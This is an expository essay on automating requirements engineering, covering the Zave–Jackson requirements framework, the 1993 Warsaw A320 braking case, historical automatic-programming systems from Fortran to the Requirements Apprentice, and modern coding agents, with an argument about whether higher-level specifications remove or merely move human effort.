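# Automating software requirements: how far machines can elicit, formalise and check what software should do

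## Requirements, specifications and programs

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that deals with what software is for. Its practitioners find out what the users and owners of a future system need, write that down precisely enough for someone to build from, and check that what they wrote is right. The subject drew attention in the 1970s, and a research field with its own conferences and journals formed in the 1990s. Axel van Lamsweerde writes in *From Worlds to Machines* that people have repeatedly identified poor requirements as the major cause of cost overruns, late deliveries and software that disappoints its users.

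Machines now do much of the programming that comes afterwards. It is harder to say how much of the earlier work they could do without people, partly because people don't clearly distinguish between "requirement", "specification" and even "program" in ordinary talk. Van Lamsweerde recalls that researchers confused them for years too.

### The machine and its environment

The distinctions in use today come largely from two computer scientists, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) begins by separating the machine, which is the computer with the software to be built, from the environment, which is the part of the world where the machine will be installed. For a lift controller, the environment includes the shaft, car, doors, motor, buttons and passengers. The machine interacts with this environment at only a few points. It can switch the motor on and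 off, set its direction, and read the buttons and the sensors at each floor. It can affect the car's position only indirectly.

A *requirement* is a statement of what should be true in the environment once the software is in use, such as that the lift comes to the requested floor when a passenger presses a button. It need not mention the computer. A *domain assumption* is something the developers take to be true of the environment whatever the software does. In Jackson's lift, for example, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds once the motor is on and set upwards. The sensor at a floor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below floor level to 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car travels 8 inches further after the motor goes off. A *specification* is a statement of how the machine must behave at its boundary with the environment, precise enough for a programmer who knows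 nothing about lifts. Here, the specification is roughly to set the motor upwards, switch it on, wait for the sensor at the requested floor to come on, and then switch the motor off. The *program* is the code that makes a particular computer behave this way.

The figures allow a check. The sensor comes on 8.25 inches below the floor, the car coasts for 8 inches, and it stops a quarter of an inch short of floor level, which is presumably good enough. But the specification contains nothing about where the car is. The requirement holds only because of certain facts about motors, sensors and cars, and Zave and Jackson's relation makes that dependence explicit:

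W, S ⊢ R

W stands for the domain assumptions (the "world"), S for the specification and R for the requirement. Jackson's 1997 paper uses E, for "environment", instead of W. The turnstile ⊢ means that R can be deduced from the terms to its left. In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach the relation to students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula". Zave claims that the framework defines exactly what it means to have finished requirements engineering.

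For the relation to hold, R must follow from W and S with no further knowledge of the environment. If the argument needs another fact about lifts, that fact belongs in W, where somebody can question it. The statements must also be consistent with one another, as van Lamsweerde notes, because anything follows from a contradiction. A separate argument shows that the program meets the specification, using only logic and the properties of the computer, so a programmer can in principle work from S alone.

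Some requirements have no specification that would satisfy them. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. The requirement is precise, but no program could satisfy it with ordinary lift equipment, because no signal at the boundary identifies which passenger pressed which button or which one left.

Domain assumptions also vary in how trustworthy they are. Some rest on physics, while others are hypotheses about conditions of use or expectations about people, such as van Lamsweerde's example that a driver who wants to set off will press the accelerator. Jackson adds that W has to describe the environment as it will be once the new system is running, and people change their habits around new systems in ways that are very hard to predict.

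### A wet runway at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw in heavy rain, and two people died. Jackson later used the aircraft's braking logic as an example, and van Lamsweerde retells it. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft by turning the engines' exhaust forwards. It is useful on the runway but dangerous in the air, so the software allows it only under certain conditions.

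- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: the software enables reverse thrust if and only if it receives pulses from the wheel sensors.
- W, first part: the sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- W, second part: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

Replacing "receives pulses" in S with "the wheels are turning", and then replacing that with "the aircraft is moving on the runway", gives R, so the deduction is valid. On a wet runway, however, a tyre can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water without turning, which makes the second part of W false. The sensors then send no pulses, and the software withholds reverse thrust as S specifies, even though the aircraft is moving down the runway, so R is not met.

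The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) states that the reversers depended on weight, not on turning wheels as in the simplified account. They would deploy only when the shock absorbers at both main landing gears were compressed, and compressing each one took a load of at least 6,300 kg. Wheel speed was an alternative condition for the ground spoilers, the panels that destroy the wings' lift after landing. The pilots came in fast because of a windshear warning and banked right against the crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, because until then the wings were still carrying too much of the weight. The crew had set the reverser levers to full about five seconds before the left gear touched down, with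 no effect, and could not override the lock-out.

The false assumption was that an aircraft on the runway presses down on both its legs. The converse assumption, that an aircraft in flight does not, held throughout, and it keeps the reversers shut in the air. The commission found the aircraft serviceable, and the reversers began to move within about three seconds of the left gear's contact. Even thorough testing of the software against its specification would have found nothing wrong. The commission recommended, among other things, that the manufacturer study an emergency override, which would change S rather than repair the program.

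The commission gave as the accident's cause the crew's decisions after the windshear warning, including the decision to continue a landing they could still have abandoned. It listed the design of the braking systems as something that also affected what the crew could do. *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, a page that collects the technical literature, mentions a later analysis by Michael Höhl and Peter Ladkin, which found fundamental causal factors that the official report describes but leaves off its list of causes. The point about specifications holds however the blame is divided. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin recommends that wherever a specification has a variable for a condition in the environment, it should have a second variable for the sensed value of that condition. The specification then keeps "on the ground" separate from "sensed as on the ground", and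 someone has to state when the two agree.

### Four activities

Turning a need into a program usually involves several people. *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (Rich and Waters, 1992) gives the example of a company that wants a new accounting system. A manager identifies the need and describes it briefly and vaguely. An accounting expert turns this description into a detailed requirement in the vocabulary of accountants, a systems analyst turns the requirement into a specification in the vocabulary of programmers, and a programmer writes the code. Someone who knows nothing about programming never talks directly to someone who knows nothing about accounting. A machine that replaced the whole chain would need to know about both.

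The work along the chain falls into four activities, which later evidence about machines will treat separately because a system can be good at one and poor at another. (The boundaries vary by author. SWEBOK's *Chapter 1*, from the profession's guide to its own body of knowledge, divides requirements work into elicitation, analysis, specification and validation.)

| Activity | Takes in | Puts out |
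|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | People with needs, their documents, their present way of working | Requirements and domain assumptions in ordinary language |
| Formalisation | Statements in ordinary language | Statements with an exact meaning that a machine can check |
| Verification | A program and its specification | A proof or test results, or a case where the program departs from the specification |
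| Validation | A specification or a running program, and the people it should serve | A judgement that it is what they need, or a list of corrections |

Elicitation starts from *stakeholders*, the people or bodies whose needs the software should serve or whom it will affect. For the accounting system they include the manager, the clerks, the auditors and the tax office. Much of what they know is *tacit knowledge*, which they leave unstated because it seems too obvious or is hard to put into words. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, describe interviews as the main technique for bringing it out. They expect large language models, the programs trained on vast amounts of text that underlie current AI systems, to be weak at this. Needs that nobody has stated are unlikely to be in the training text, and a model's accuracy on a question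 tends to rise with the number of training documents that bear on it. This is an inference rather than a measurement on requirements tasks. It seems strongest for the peculiarities of one office and weaker for what every accountant knows but clients don't mention, since textbooks record much of that.

The hard part of formalisation is fixing what the words refer to. Jackson asks what an airline means by a "flight", such as whether a cancelled flight counts as one and whether two planes can fly the same one. He proposes starting from a small number of terms, each with a written rule for recognising the thing in the world, and defining everything else from those. Landings, take-offs and planes are safe to start from, but flights are not. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an indicator on the control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open, because the indicator tracked the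 current in the electromagnet that worked the valve rather than the valve's position. Jackson blames the lack of an explicit rule for what "valve shut" meant. He concludes from such cases that a claim that a system will satisfy its requirements can be no more accurate than the match between the claim's terms and the world.

Verification is the activity best suited to machines, because both of its inputs can be formal. It catches failures such as the programming errors in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which Jackson contrasts with failures like the one at Warsaw. Once W, S and R are all formal, a machine can also check the deduction that connects them, but logic alone cannot establish that W is true or that R is what anybody wants.

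Those two questions belong to validation. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car that releases its handbrake automatically when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver wants to set off. Engine speed also rises when the air conditioning starts, so on a hot day the controller would release the brake when the driver did not want to move, while still meeting its specification. To find such cases, he negates each doubtful assumption and searches systematically for circumstances that would make the negation true. Part of that search can follow formal rules. Domain experts then judge which circumstances are likely and which are serious. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, also describes validation as highly dependent on domain knowledge.

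### What "without people" could mean

The systems at issue today are mostly *coding agents*, which are language models that plan, write, run and revise software using tools such as a file editor and a command line. The model produces a step, a tool carries it out, and the result, including any error messages, becomes input for the next step. People often give these agents *underspecified* requests, which are requests that several different programs would satisfy, though the person wants only some of those programs.

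Breaux and Singhal distinguish AI-assisted requirements work, in which the system helps a person complete a task, from AI-driven work, in which the system completes the whole task, even if a person started it. An interviewer who uses software to suggest follow-up questions is doing AI-assisted work, while an interview conducted by an agent is AI-driven. The distinction applies to each task separately, so a project could use AI-driven formalisation while people do the tasks before and after it. In a review of research published since 2020, which they describe as neither systematic nor comprehensive, they found that AI had mainly supported elicitation, the extraction of requirements from existing documents, and analysis.

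"Machine-driven" is therefore a weaker claim than "without people", which has at least four senses. It can mean that no person writes the requirements or the specification, because an agent drafts them from what the company's accountant says. It can mean that no person answers questions, because the agent works from old ledgers, tax rules and the existing software. It can also mean that no person approves the result before the company uses it, or that no person is the source of the need.

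In practice, the first three can occur separately. An agent that interviews the accountant does the writing, but the accountant still has to answer its questions. An agent that works from documents alone may still hand its draft to a manager to sign. If all three were removed, the company would still need its accounts done, so the software could still be right or wrong even if nobody checked. The fourth sense removes that need too, which leaves validation without a standard to apply unless something else supplies one. Jackson's framework does allow for needs that come from machines. For the developers of an operating system's kernel, the environment is the rest of the computer and the programs that run on it, and the requirements concern what those programs should get. But those programs are normally there because some person wanted them.

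## What automatic programming automated, from assemblers to coding agents

In the 1940s Saul Gorn, a mathematician at the US Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground, wrote a paper called *Is Automatic Programming Feasible?* Programmers at the time punched holes in paper tape by hand and read their programs off the holes. Gorn proposed that they write a short code for each instruction and let the computer punch the tape. Programmers would now call his system an assembler. He was right that this was feasible, though a person still had to choose every instruction. David Parnas, who recounted the story in 1985, thought "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time.

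### Compilers and the claims for Fortran

A compiler translates a whole program from a language that suits people into instructions for a particular machine. Alick Glennie wrote an early one, Autocode, for the Manchester Mark 1 computer in 1952. IBM released its Fortran compiler in 1957, after John Backus's team put about 18 person-years into it. A scientist could type something close to an ordinary formula, and the compiler chose the instructions and where in memory to keep each number.

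IBM predicted in its preliminary report of 1954 that Fortran would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". In 1957 the Fortran team described a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a job in four hours, using 47 statements that the compiler turned into about 1,000 machine instructions. He estimated that coding it by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging time. This is a single example chosen by the people who built the compiler, and the three days are a guess, but there is little doubt that Fortran reduced the work of coding. Rich and Waters wrote in 1992 that Fortran was arguably a greater step than anything since, because it let so many more scientists use a computer without hiring a programmer.

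The same anecdote counts against the prediction about debugging. The programmer's first output was wrong, and he traced the error to a statement he had written. A compiler translates a wrong formula as accurately as a right one. Fortran's early users also had an advantage that later projects often lacked. The scientist who needed the answer often wrote the program, so nobody had to explain the requirement to anyone else.

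### Balzer and the imprecise specification

By the early 1970s compilers were ordinary tools and researchers had moved the term to a harder target. Balzer (1973), in *A Global View of Automatic Programming*, proposed that people describe a problem entirely in the terms of their own field, without mentioning arrays, lists or any other data structure. He conjectured that every computable problem has a solution that can be stated this way, as a sequence of actions on the things in the field. His proposed system had four phases:

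- Problem acquisition builds a model of the user's field and of the task, from a conversation in English.
- Process transformation turns the task into a procedure, if the user has not already described one.
- Model verification establishes that the procedure is the one the user wants.
- Automatic coding produces an efficient program.

Balzer left verification, which this report calls validation, to the user. He expected the coding phase to produce only correct code, but thought testing would still be needed because the earlier phases would rely on rules of thumb and could get the problem wrong. The machine could help by generating test cases where its interpretation was uncertain, but the user would have to look at the results.

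Balzer also thought in 1973 that understanding English "should not be a bottleneck". Two years later his own project needed a parser that did not exist, and his team converted the English sentences into structured form by hand. Balzer (1975), in *Imprecise Program Specification*, describes that project. Its test case was a 14-sentence description of a system that distributes incoming messages to offices, which the team had extracted and simplified from the manual of a real system. The description has gaps of the kind people hardly notice, and Balzer worked out rules for filling them from context:

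- A missing object. One sentence assigns certain offices to a message "if they have not already been assigned", without naming what they might have been assigned to. It could be a message or a search key. But these offices come from a key to begin with, so on that reading the test would always have the same answer and there would be no reason to write it. The rule therefore picks the message.
- A missing order. No sentence places the search for keys before the assignment of an office. Since assignments happen only when the search finds a key, the search must come first.
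- A missing quantity. The description calls for replacing line feeds with spaces and gives no number of spaces. The rule treats the number as irrelevant and uses two. (A later step removes redundant spaces, so in this case it really is irrelevant.)

These rules rest on the assumption that people are trying to be helpful, and leave something out only when it doesn't matter or when one reading is obvious to them. If so, shallow reasoning should be enough to restore what they left out. The assumption usually seems fair, but it failed in Balzer's own example. The description said that the number of copies an office receives "is a function of" whether the office must act on the message or merely be informed. Balzer's team took this to be the only factor, but the people who wrote the description had others in mind as well. Balzer noted that the resulting bug would show only in the behaviour of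 the running program.

In 1975 the system was a design with some working parts. The component meant to organise the actions into a program was largely unwritten, and the team had built only the rules needed for this one example. Balzer hoped that by the end of 1976 the system could take in a new field of similar size in under a week.

Balzer, Neil Goldman and David Wile had a running prototype by 1977. McCune's *Building Program Models Incrementally from Informal Descriptions* (1979) calls it SAFE and describes how it worked. A person supplied a paragraph of English that had already been parsed. SAFE extracted the relations between things in the field, then inferred the order of the actions. Finally, it ran the draft program symbolically, with placeholders instead of data, and used the results to fill in missing operands and produce a complete program. The three passes ran without interaction,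 so if SAFE couldn't resolve a contradiction, the person had to change the description and start again. The team reported results on a few informal specifications, which is enough to show that context can complete a partial description, but not how often it would do so correctly in a new field.

### PSI and the Program Model Builder

PSI, a larger system developed at Stanford under Cordell Green, let the user supply information a piece at a time. One part of PSI turned English sentences into small program fragments, and another did the same for worked examples. McCune's Program Model Builder assembled the fragments into a complete high-level program, and another group of modules translated it into efficient Lisp.

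McCune traces the construction of a program that reads in a concept and then classifies scenes against it. A sentence such as "The algorithm first inputs the concept and then classifies it" produces a fragment with two named steps. The model builder creates an empty template for each step and issues a question about what kind of step it is. Further information identifies the first step as an input operation. The next sentence describes the second step as a loop with one exit condition. The exit test must be inside the loop, but no fragment has yet given its position, so the model builder sets up a "demon", a rule that runs when a particular piece of information arrives. When a later fragment lists the exit condition among the steps of the loop's body, the demon runs and confirms that the test is in a legal place. A second demon then adds the instruction that leaves the loop. By this point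 the model builder has processed five of the 32 fragments.

The person in this exchange is already programming, though in English. McCune designed the system for programmers and states that the descriptions had to be algorithmic. The model builder could check that the fragments fitted together into a legal program, but it had no standard for judging whether the program was worth having.

The programs were also small. McCune reports that one model, which tests whether one set contains another, had 52 constructs, and another, which looks things up in a table, had 54. The model builder could not undo a fragment once it had accepted it, a serious limitation for anyone still working out what they want. McCune counted PSI's lack of knowledge about the application among its weakest points, because it forced the user to do too much.

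### What the oil-well analysts knew

David Barstow had worked on PSI before he joined the research laboratory of Schlumberger, whose instruments travel up oil wells and record properties such as electrical resistance at each depth. Analysts then use software to estimate from these readings, for example, how much of the space in the rock holds oil. In *A Perspective on Automatic Programming*, Barstow examined several of these programs, which ran from 50 to 200 pages of Fortran. In a typical one, about a quarter of the calculating code applied the equations, and the rest dealt with special situations, such as a computed water content above 100 per cent. He concluded that the software was hard to write because it drew on so much knowledge, and that the algorithms were easy, although most research on automatic programming had concentrated on them.

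One of his examples shows how an analyst uses that knowledge. The analyst wants to know the make-up of a rock and has seven equations in seven unknowns. Any algebra package could solve them and generate a program, but an experienced analyst wouldn't do this, because two of the equations, for gamma rays and for resistance, are only rough approximations. The analyst instead deals with the solid rock separately from the fluid, using the more reliable measurements, which leaves four equations in five unknowns, one equation too few. But two of the unknowns in this rock are quartz and silt, which is essentially ground-up quartz, and the two remaining instruments respond to both in the same way. The analyst therefore treats them as one material, solves the four equations, and separates quartz from silt afterwards by other means.

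A program that solved the original seven equations would meet its specification exactly but give poor answers. The facts about gamma rays and silt are, in the previous section's terms, domain assumptions. A customer would be unlikely to mention them to another analyst, who would already know them.

Barstow's group had built φ0, which generated small test programs from equations. Analysts entered the equations in their usual notation through icons and menus, and φ0 solved them and wrote Lisp or Fortran. The group aimed to produce in seconds or minutes what took analysts hours or days. φ0 never came into wide use, and Barstow's main explanation is that its scope was too narrow. It accepted only equations, but analysts think of some of their work as sequences and conditions, such as calculating as if there were no light oil or gas and reconsidering if the result looks implausible. Barstow concluded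 that an automatic programming system has to be specific to a field. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one field, though McCune's experience with PSI points the same way.

### A dialogue with the Requirements Apprentice

Rich and Waters's Programmer's Apprentice project at MIT aimed to assist programmers rather than replace them. Its tools drew on a library of "clichés", standard pieces of programs or requirements that a person can name and combine. Using one tool, an editor called KBEmacs, a programmer typed five commands and got 55 lines of Ada that print a report on equipment repairs. The commands could be short because the library already held a cliché for a simple report.

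The Requirements Apprentice applied the same idea to an earlier stage of the work. *The Requirements Apprentice* (Reubenstein and Waters, 1991) contrasts it with most requirements tools of the time, which started from a formal description. It aimed to support the stage at which incompleteness, ambiguity and contradiction are inevitable (Rich and Waters, *Toward a Requirements Apprentice*). Its user was a requirements analyst who would already have talked to the customer. The published session concerns a database for a university library, though the tool's collection of clichés contained nothing specific to libraries.

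1. The analyst declares the database to be the system and the university library to be part of the environment, which the software cannot change.
2. The analyst enters that the database "tracks" the library. The tool classifies the database as a tracking system and lists three open issues. "Tracks" has several possible meanings, "library" has no definition, and the possible states of the library are missing.
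3. The analyst defines a library as a kind of repository whose items are books. The clichés do include repositories, with slots for items, patrons and staff. A book is a physical object with a title, an author and an ISBN, and an ISBN uniquely identifies a book.
4. "Check out" is a transaction that records the removal of books. From this the tool infers that the database must keep a history as well as the current state. The analyst defines "check in" simply as the inverse of "check out", and the tool derives the details.
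5. The analyst adds two more transactions that record removals. "Unshelf" removes a book, and "unshelf all" removes every book with a given ISBN. The tool reports a conflict, because the two definitions come to the same thing. If an ISBN picks out a single book, the set of all books with that ISBN has one member.
6. The analyst requests an explanation and gets a long derivation, ending in a list of more than twenty premises. The analyst then realises that "book" has been standing both for a physical copy and for the work that many copies share.
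7. The analyst tells the tool to replace "book" with "copy of book". It displays each statement that uses the word, and the analyst decides case by case. The library now holds copies, and copies are physical objects, but an ISBN still identifies a book.

Rich and Waters point out that the same confusion appears in the published benchmark on which they based the session. The tool detected it without any knowledge of libraries, from a general expectation that two terms should not mean the same thing unless someone has declared them synonyms. But the conflict could equally have meant that one of the two transactions was redundant, and it took a person who knew that libraries buy several copies of a book to rule that out.

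The session is a demonstration by the tool's builders, and the analyst's lines are English paraphrases of input typed in a formal language. Lefelhocz (1990), in *An Experiment in Knowledge Acquisition for Software Requirements*, tried the Requirements Apprentice on air traffic control and found that the same techniques worked and some clichés carried over. This is encouraging, but two examples are few. Lefelhocz also found that the tool's summaries of contradictions needed improvement, as the twenty premises in the session suggest.

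### Why the systems stayed small

*A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming* (Balzer, 1985), a retrospective on the work of Balzer's own group, defines the field as having four parts: an automatic compiler, a way to acquire the high-level specification, a way to determine that it is the intended one, and a way, possibly interactive, to translate it into a lower-level specification that the compiler can handle. By this definition, a machine that writes flawless code from a specification does about half the job. None of the systems described above had all four parts working at a useful scale, and a person always had to judge by inspection whether the specification was the intended one.

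Rich and Waters explained the state of automatic programming by a trade-off. People hoped for systems that ordinary users could talk to, that worked in any field and that were fully automatic. Every approach that made progress gave up one of these goals. High-level languages gave up communication with ordinary users, φ0 gave up generality, and the Requirements Apprentice gave up full automation.

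The trade-off seems to come mostly from the problem Barstow and McCune ran into. A brief description works only if the listener can fill in the rest, and researchers had to give the machine the knowledge to do that by hand, one rule or cliché at a time. Balzer had expected that rules added for new fields might interfere with the old ones. Barstow found that knowledge of log interpretation was constantly changing, so the task of entering it would never be finished, even for that one field. English also remained a barrier. In 1992 Rich and Waters still judged conversation in natural language to be far beyond artificial intelligence, and the topic had largely dropped out of research on automatic programming.

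### What language models changed

Language models overcame both obstacles with an approach that none of these researchers had been pursuing. They learn much of what people know about accounting, libraries and loops from their training text, without anyone writing it down as rules. In 2021 OpenAI described Codex, a language model it had trained further on public code. Given the heading of a short function and a description in English, Codex wrote the function. Its first attempt was correct on 28.8 per cent of 164 test problems, which is a modest score, but no one had written any rules for those problems.

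Rich and Waters had used a task of this size in 1992 to illustrate the attractions and hazards of English. Their function takes a string and returns the value of the octal number in it, or −1 if there isn't one. The description doesn't say whether the number may have a minus sign, or what should happen if it is too large for the computer to represent. Their own Pascal version allows no sign, since a valid −1 would look like a failure, and it lets large numbers overflow. A language model given the same description also has to handle signs and overflow somehow. Better models write the function more reliably, but the description still doesn't specify what the function should do in these cases.

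Later systems could work on whole projects instead of single functions. By 2025 people were describing entire applications to a model in conversation and accepting the code with little or no review, a practice called "vibe coding". They ran the result, saw what was wrong and asked for changes. The coding agents of 2026 do more of this cycle themselves, often across many files of existing code. Language models can also translate English into formal logic, which would once have taken a separate research project for each field.

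Measured against Balzer's four parts, this is a very large advance in acquiring a specification from ordinary language and in everything that comes after it. Checking that the specification is the intended one has changed much less. Running a vibe-coded application to see whether it is right is what Balzer described in 1973 as model verification. The position is arguably worse in one respect, because a language model can fill a gap in the specification without recording that there was one. Each of Balzer's assumptions came from a rule that a person could find and dispute, and the Requirements Apprentice kept a list of open issues. A language model will list its assumptions on request, but nothing guarantees that the list is complete.

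The table sets out how the division of labour moved.

| Step | A person supplied | The machine produced | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler, 1940s–50s | Every instruction, as a short code | The instructions in the machine's own form | Everything except the encoding |
| Fortran, 1957 | Formulas and the order of steps | Machine instructions and the layout of memory | Choosing the method, correcting the formulas, checking the results |
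| SAFE, 1977 | A paragraph of English, already parsed | A program with missing details filled in from context | Rewriting the paragraph after a contradiction, watching for misreadings |
| PSI, 1979 | An algorithm described in English or by examples | A complete Lisp program | Designing the algorithm, supplying all knowledge of the application |
| φ0, early 1980s | Equations in the analysts' notation | A Lisp or Fortran test program | Choosing equations that suit the rock, anything that isn't an equation |
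| Requirements Apprentice, around 1990 | Statements in a formal input language | Inferences, open issues and conflicts | Talking to the customer, diagnosing conflicts, writing the program |
| Codex, 2021 | A function's heading and a description | The function | Dividing the work into functions, testing them |
| Coding agents, 2026 | A request in ordinary language, often underspecified | Working software, with the gaps filled in | Having the need, noticing wrong assumptions, judging the result |

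## Does a higher-level specification remove human effort or move it?

In every row of the table above, people still have work to do. One explanation is that machines only take over writing down what people decide. On this view, a higher-level specification changes the language people work in, and the effort of deciding what the program should do moves to that level.

Parnas (1985) made a well-known version of the argument in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, a collection of eight short essays he had submitted when he resigned from a panel for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. His essay on automatic programming considers two kinds of input. If the input describes an algorithm, writing it is still programming, and little has changed. If the input describes only the desired result, the machine has to find an algorithm,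 and in Parnas's experience it usually found a very inefficient one. He added that people make mistakes when they describe results, just as they do when they write algorithms.

The general claim, that effort moves and does not disappear, needs four premises:

- A working program settles a very large number of choices.
- A short description leaves most of those choices open.
- Someone has to settle them.
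- Only people can.

If all four hold, a short description saves some typing, and people have to deal later with the choices it left open, either as questions or as faults in the finished program. But some of the four could hold without the others.

### Choices in a cash machine

Rich and Waters include the idea that requirements can be complete in their list of myths about automatic programming. Their counterexample is the software for a cash machine. One sentence can describe a withdrawal, in which the customer inserts a card, enters a password, picks an account and an amount, and takes the money. A programmer who started from that sentence would soon need to know what each screen shows and how the customer chooses between accounts. The programmer would also need to know what to compare the password with, how to protect the central password file from fraud inside the bank, how fast the answer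 must come back, and whether to do anything about cards that have been tampered with. A complete requirement would also list every error that could occur in the customer's input, the machine, the bank's computer or the lines between them, and say how to handle each one. The bank also wants the program to be efficient, easy to modify, cheap and ready soon. It would have to trade these goals off against one another, and it can hardly state all the trade-offs in advance.

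A program settles many choices, most of which a short description leaves open. Rich and Waters nonetheless concluded that a requirement can be very incomplete and still be good enough to build from. They compared requirements to contracts. There is no practical limit to what a contract would have to contain to pin down an adversary, but contracts work between parties who make an effort in good faith. Similarly, a programmer acting in good faith makes reasonable assumptions about whatever the customer left out.

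*Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, an essay by a researcher in formal verification, sets a stricter standard. A company's specification should be so precise that the company would accept any program that meets it, even one written by its biggest competitor. Rich and Waters thought nobody could write a specification that would constrain such an adversary. The essay's model is SQL, the common language for querying databases. To list customers with overdue bills, a user writes a query that defines which customers belong on the list. The database engine decides how to find them and may return them in any order unless the query specifies one. The query leaves these choices open on purpose because the user doesn't care about them.

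The two positions suit different programs. A user who writes a query mostly wants the right rows, so the competitor would have little room to do harm. The competitor could still make the query slow, and the essay concedes that SQL queries don't usually include requirements on speed. A competitor who wrote the cash-machine software could satisfy every written condition and still produce screens that customers find baffling. SQL does weaken Parnas's dilemma, because a query describes a result and database engines often produce it well enough without further help. But it doesn't remove the dilemma entirely, since the essay also mentions users who spend a great deal of time adjusting queries for speed.

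### Work that disappeared

Fortran suggests that a higher-level specification can remove some human effort rather than just move it. Its compiler took over choosing where in memory to keep each number. The choice still had to be made, but people did not face a harder question about requirements in its place. A manager who wants a payroll system has no opinion about memory addresses.

The usual account of why this was possible comes from *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986), which divides the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essence of a program is a structure of interlocking concepts, made up of data, relationships among the data, algorithms and function calls. The accidental difficulties come from expressing that structure in a programming language and fitting it to a machine. High-level languages removed a whole layer of accidental difficulty, and Brooks reported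 that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. He argued that "the hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it", and did not expect artificial intelligence to bring a comparable gain.

The distinction explains Fortran well, but it doesn't separate what people must do from what machines can do. Brooks counted the design of algorithms and data structures as essential, along with the requirements, and coding agents now do a good deal of that design. He noticed some early exceptions himself, such as systems that generated sorting programs or solved differential equations from a statement of the problem. They worked because a few parameters described each problem, many methods of solution were already known, and there were explicit rules for choosing among them. Brooks found it hard to imagine how this technique could extend to ordinary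 software, but language models have since extended it without the explicit rules.

His view of requirements has lasted better. He thought that deciding precisely what to build was the hardest part of the work, and that clients usually don't know what they want in enough detail. Much of the complexity is also arbitrary, because software has to conform to institutions and other systems that different people designed at different times. For example, nobody can work out a company's holiday-pay rules by reasoning alone.

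### A limit on the speed-up

How much a better tool can save depends on how much of the work it leaves alone. Suppose that specification, including finding out what is wanted and checking the description, takes a share *s* of the human effort in a project. A tool lets people do everything else *k* times faster. The project then takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* of the original effort, and the gain is the inverse of that:

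gain = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

In a 100-hour project with *s* = 0.3 and *k* = 10, specification still takes 30 hours and the other 70 hours shrink to 7, so the total is 37 hours and the gain is about 2.7. Even if the other 70 hours vanished, the 30 hours of specification would remain, so the gain can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

| Share of effort in specification | Gain if the rest is 2 times faster | Gain if the rest is 10 times faster | Ceiling |
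|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |

Brooks pointed out that removing all accidental work would not bring a tenfold gain unless it made up more than nine-tenths of the effort, and he believed it didn't. If high-level languages did bring the fivefold gain credited to them, the work they left untouched was at most a fifth of the original total, but it could have been most of what remained, and each later language had less to remove.

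The formula also shows how effort can seem to move when it hasn't. In the 100-hour project, specification still takes 30 hours, but the rest of the work shrinks by 63 hours, so specification's share rises from 30 per cent to 81 per cent. A developer who now spends four days out of five on specification might well conclude that the effort had moved there.

Effort literally moves to specification only if specification takes more hours than it used to. Dijkstra (1979), in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, gave a reason to expect this. He argued that communicating across an interface between people and machines is itself work, so changing the interface can add work on both sides rather than just dividing a fixed amount differently. He thought ordinary language an especially bad interface because it is easy to write nonsense in it that isn't obvious, while formal symbols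 come with a few simple rules that exclude most nonsense. He also argued that Greek mathematics stalled because it relied on words and pictures, and that modern mathematics became possible only with the notations of people such as Vieta, Descartes and Leibniz.

Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to use as to make. The spread of vibe coding shows that he was wrong about small programs, but his point about the interface still applies. If explaining the task to an agent and checking what it understood add 20 hours to the project, the total becomes 57 hours and the gain falls from 2.7 to about 1.8. If they added 63 hours instead, there would be no gain.

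Faster coding can also reduce the work of specification. Parnas observed that people who haven't built a similar system before often don't know how to make the decisions in a requirements document until they can play with the system. Brooks thought it impossible for clients to specify a modern product completely and correctly before they had tried some versions of it. He recommended rapid prototypes, rough versions that perform the main functions and ignore the exceptions. An agent that can build one in an hour makes this advice much easier to follow. If prototypes halved the 30 hours of specification, the project would take 22 hours and the gain would be about 4.5, well above the ceiling. The formula is correct, but the ceiling assumes that nothing speeds up specification.

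### What a knowledgeable listener can settle

There was a good argument for the premise that only people can settle the open choices before language models acquired much of the knowledge needed to settle them. A brief description needs a knowledgeable listener, so an automatic programming system for everyone would have to be an expert in every field. In 1992, Rich and Waters saw no hint that artificial intelligence was anywhere near that. A current model asked for cash-machine software would probably hide the password on the screen and limit the number of wrong attempts without being told to do either.

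Mohammadi, Ghardallou and colleagues (2023), in *On the persistent rumors of the programmer's imminent demise*, argued that specifying requirements is the same problem whether people or AI models write the code. They thought it manageable only when the program is small enough for a short specification, or when it belongs to a product line, a family of similar programs in which most requirements are implicit and the customer only picks among known options. They concluded that AI could contribute only on a limited scale, which now looks too pessimistic. For a model trained on thousands of booking systems, another booking system is rather like a member of a product line, even if no company planned the family.

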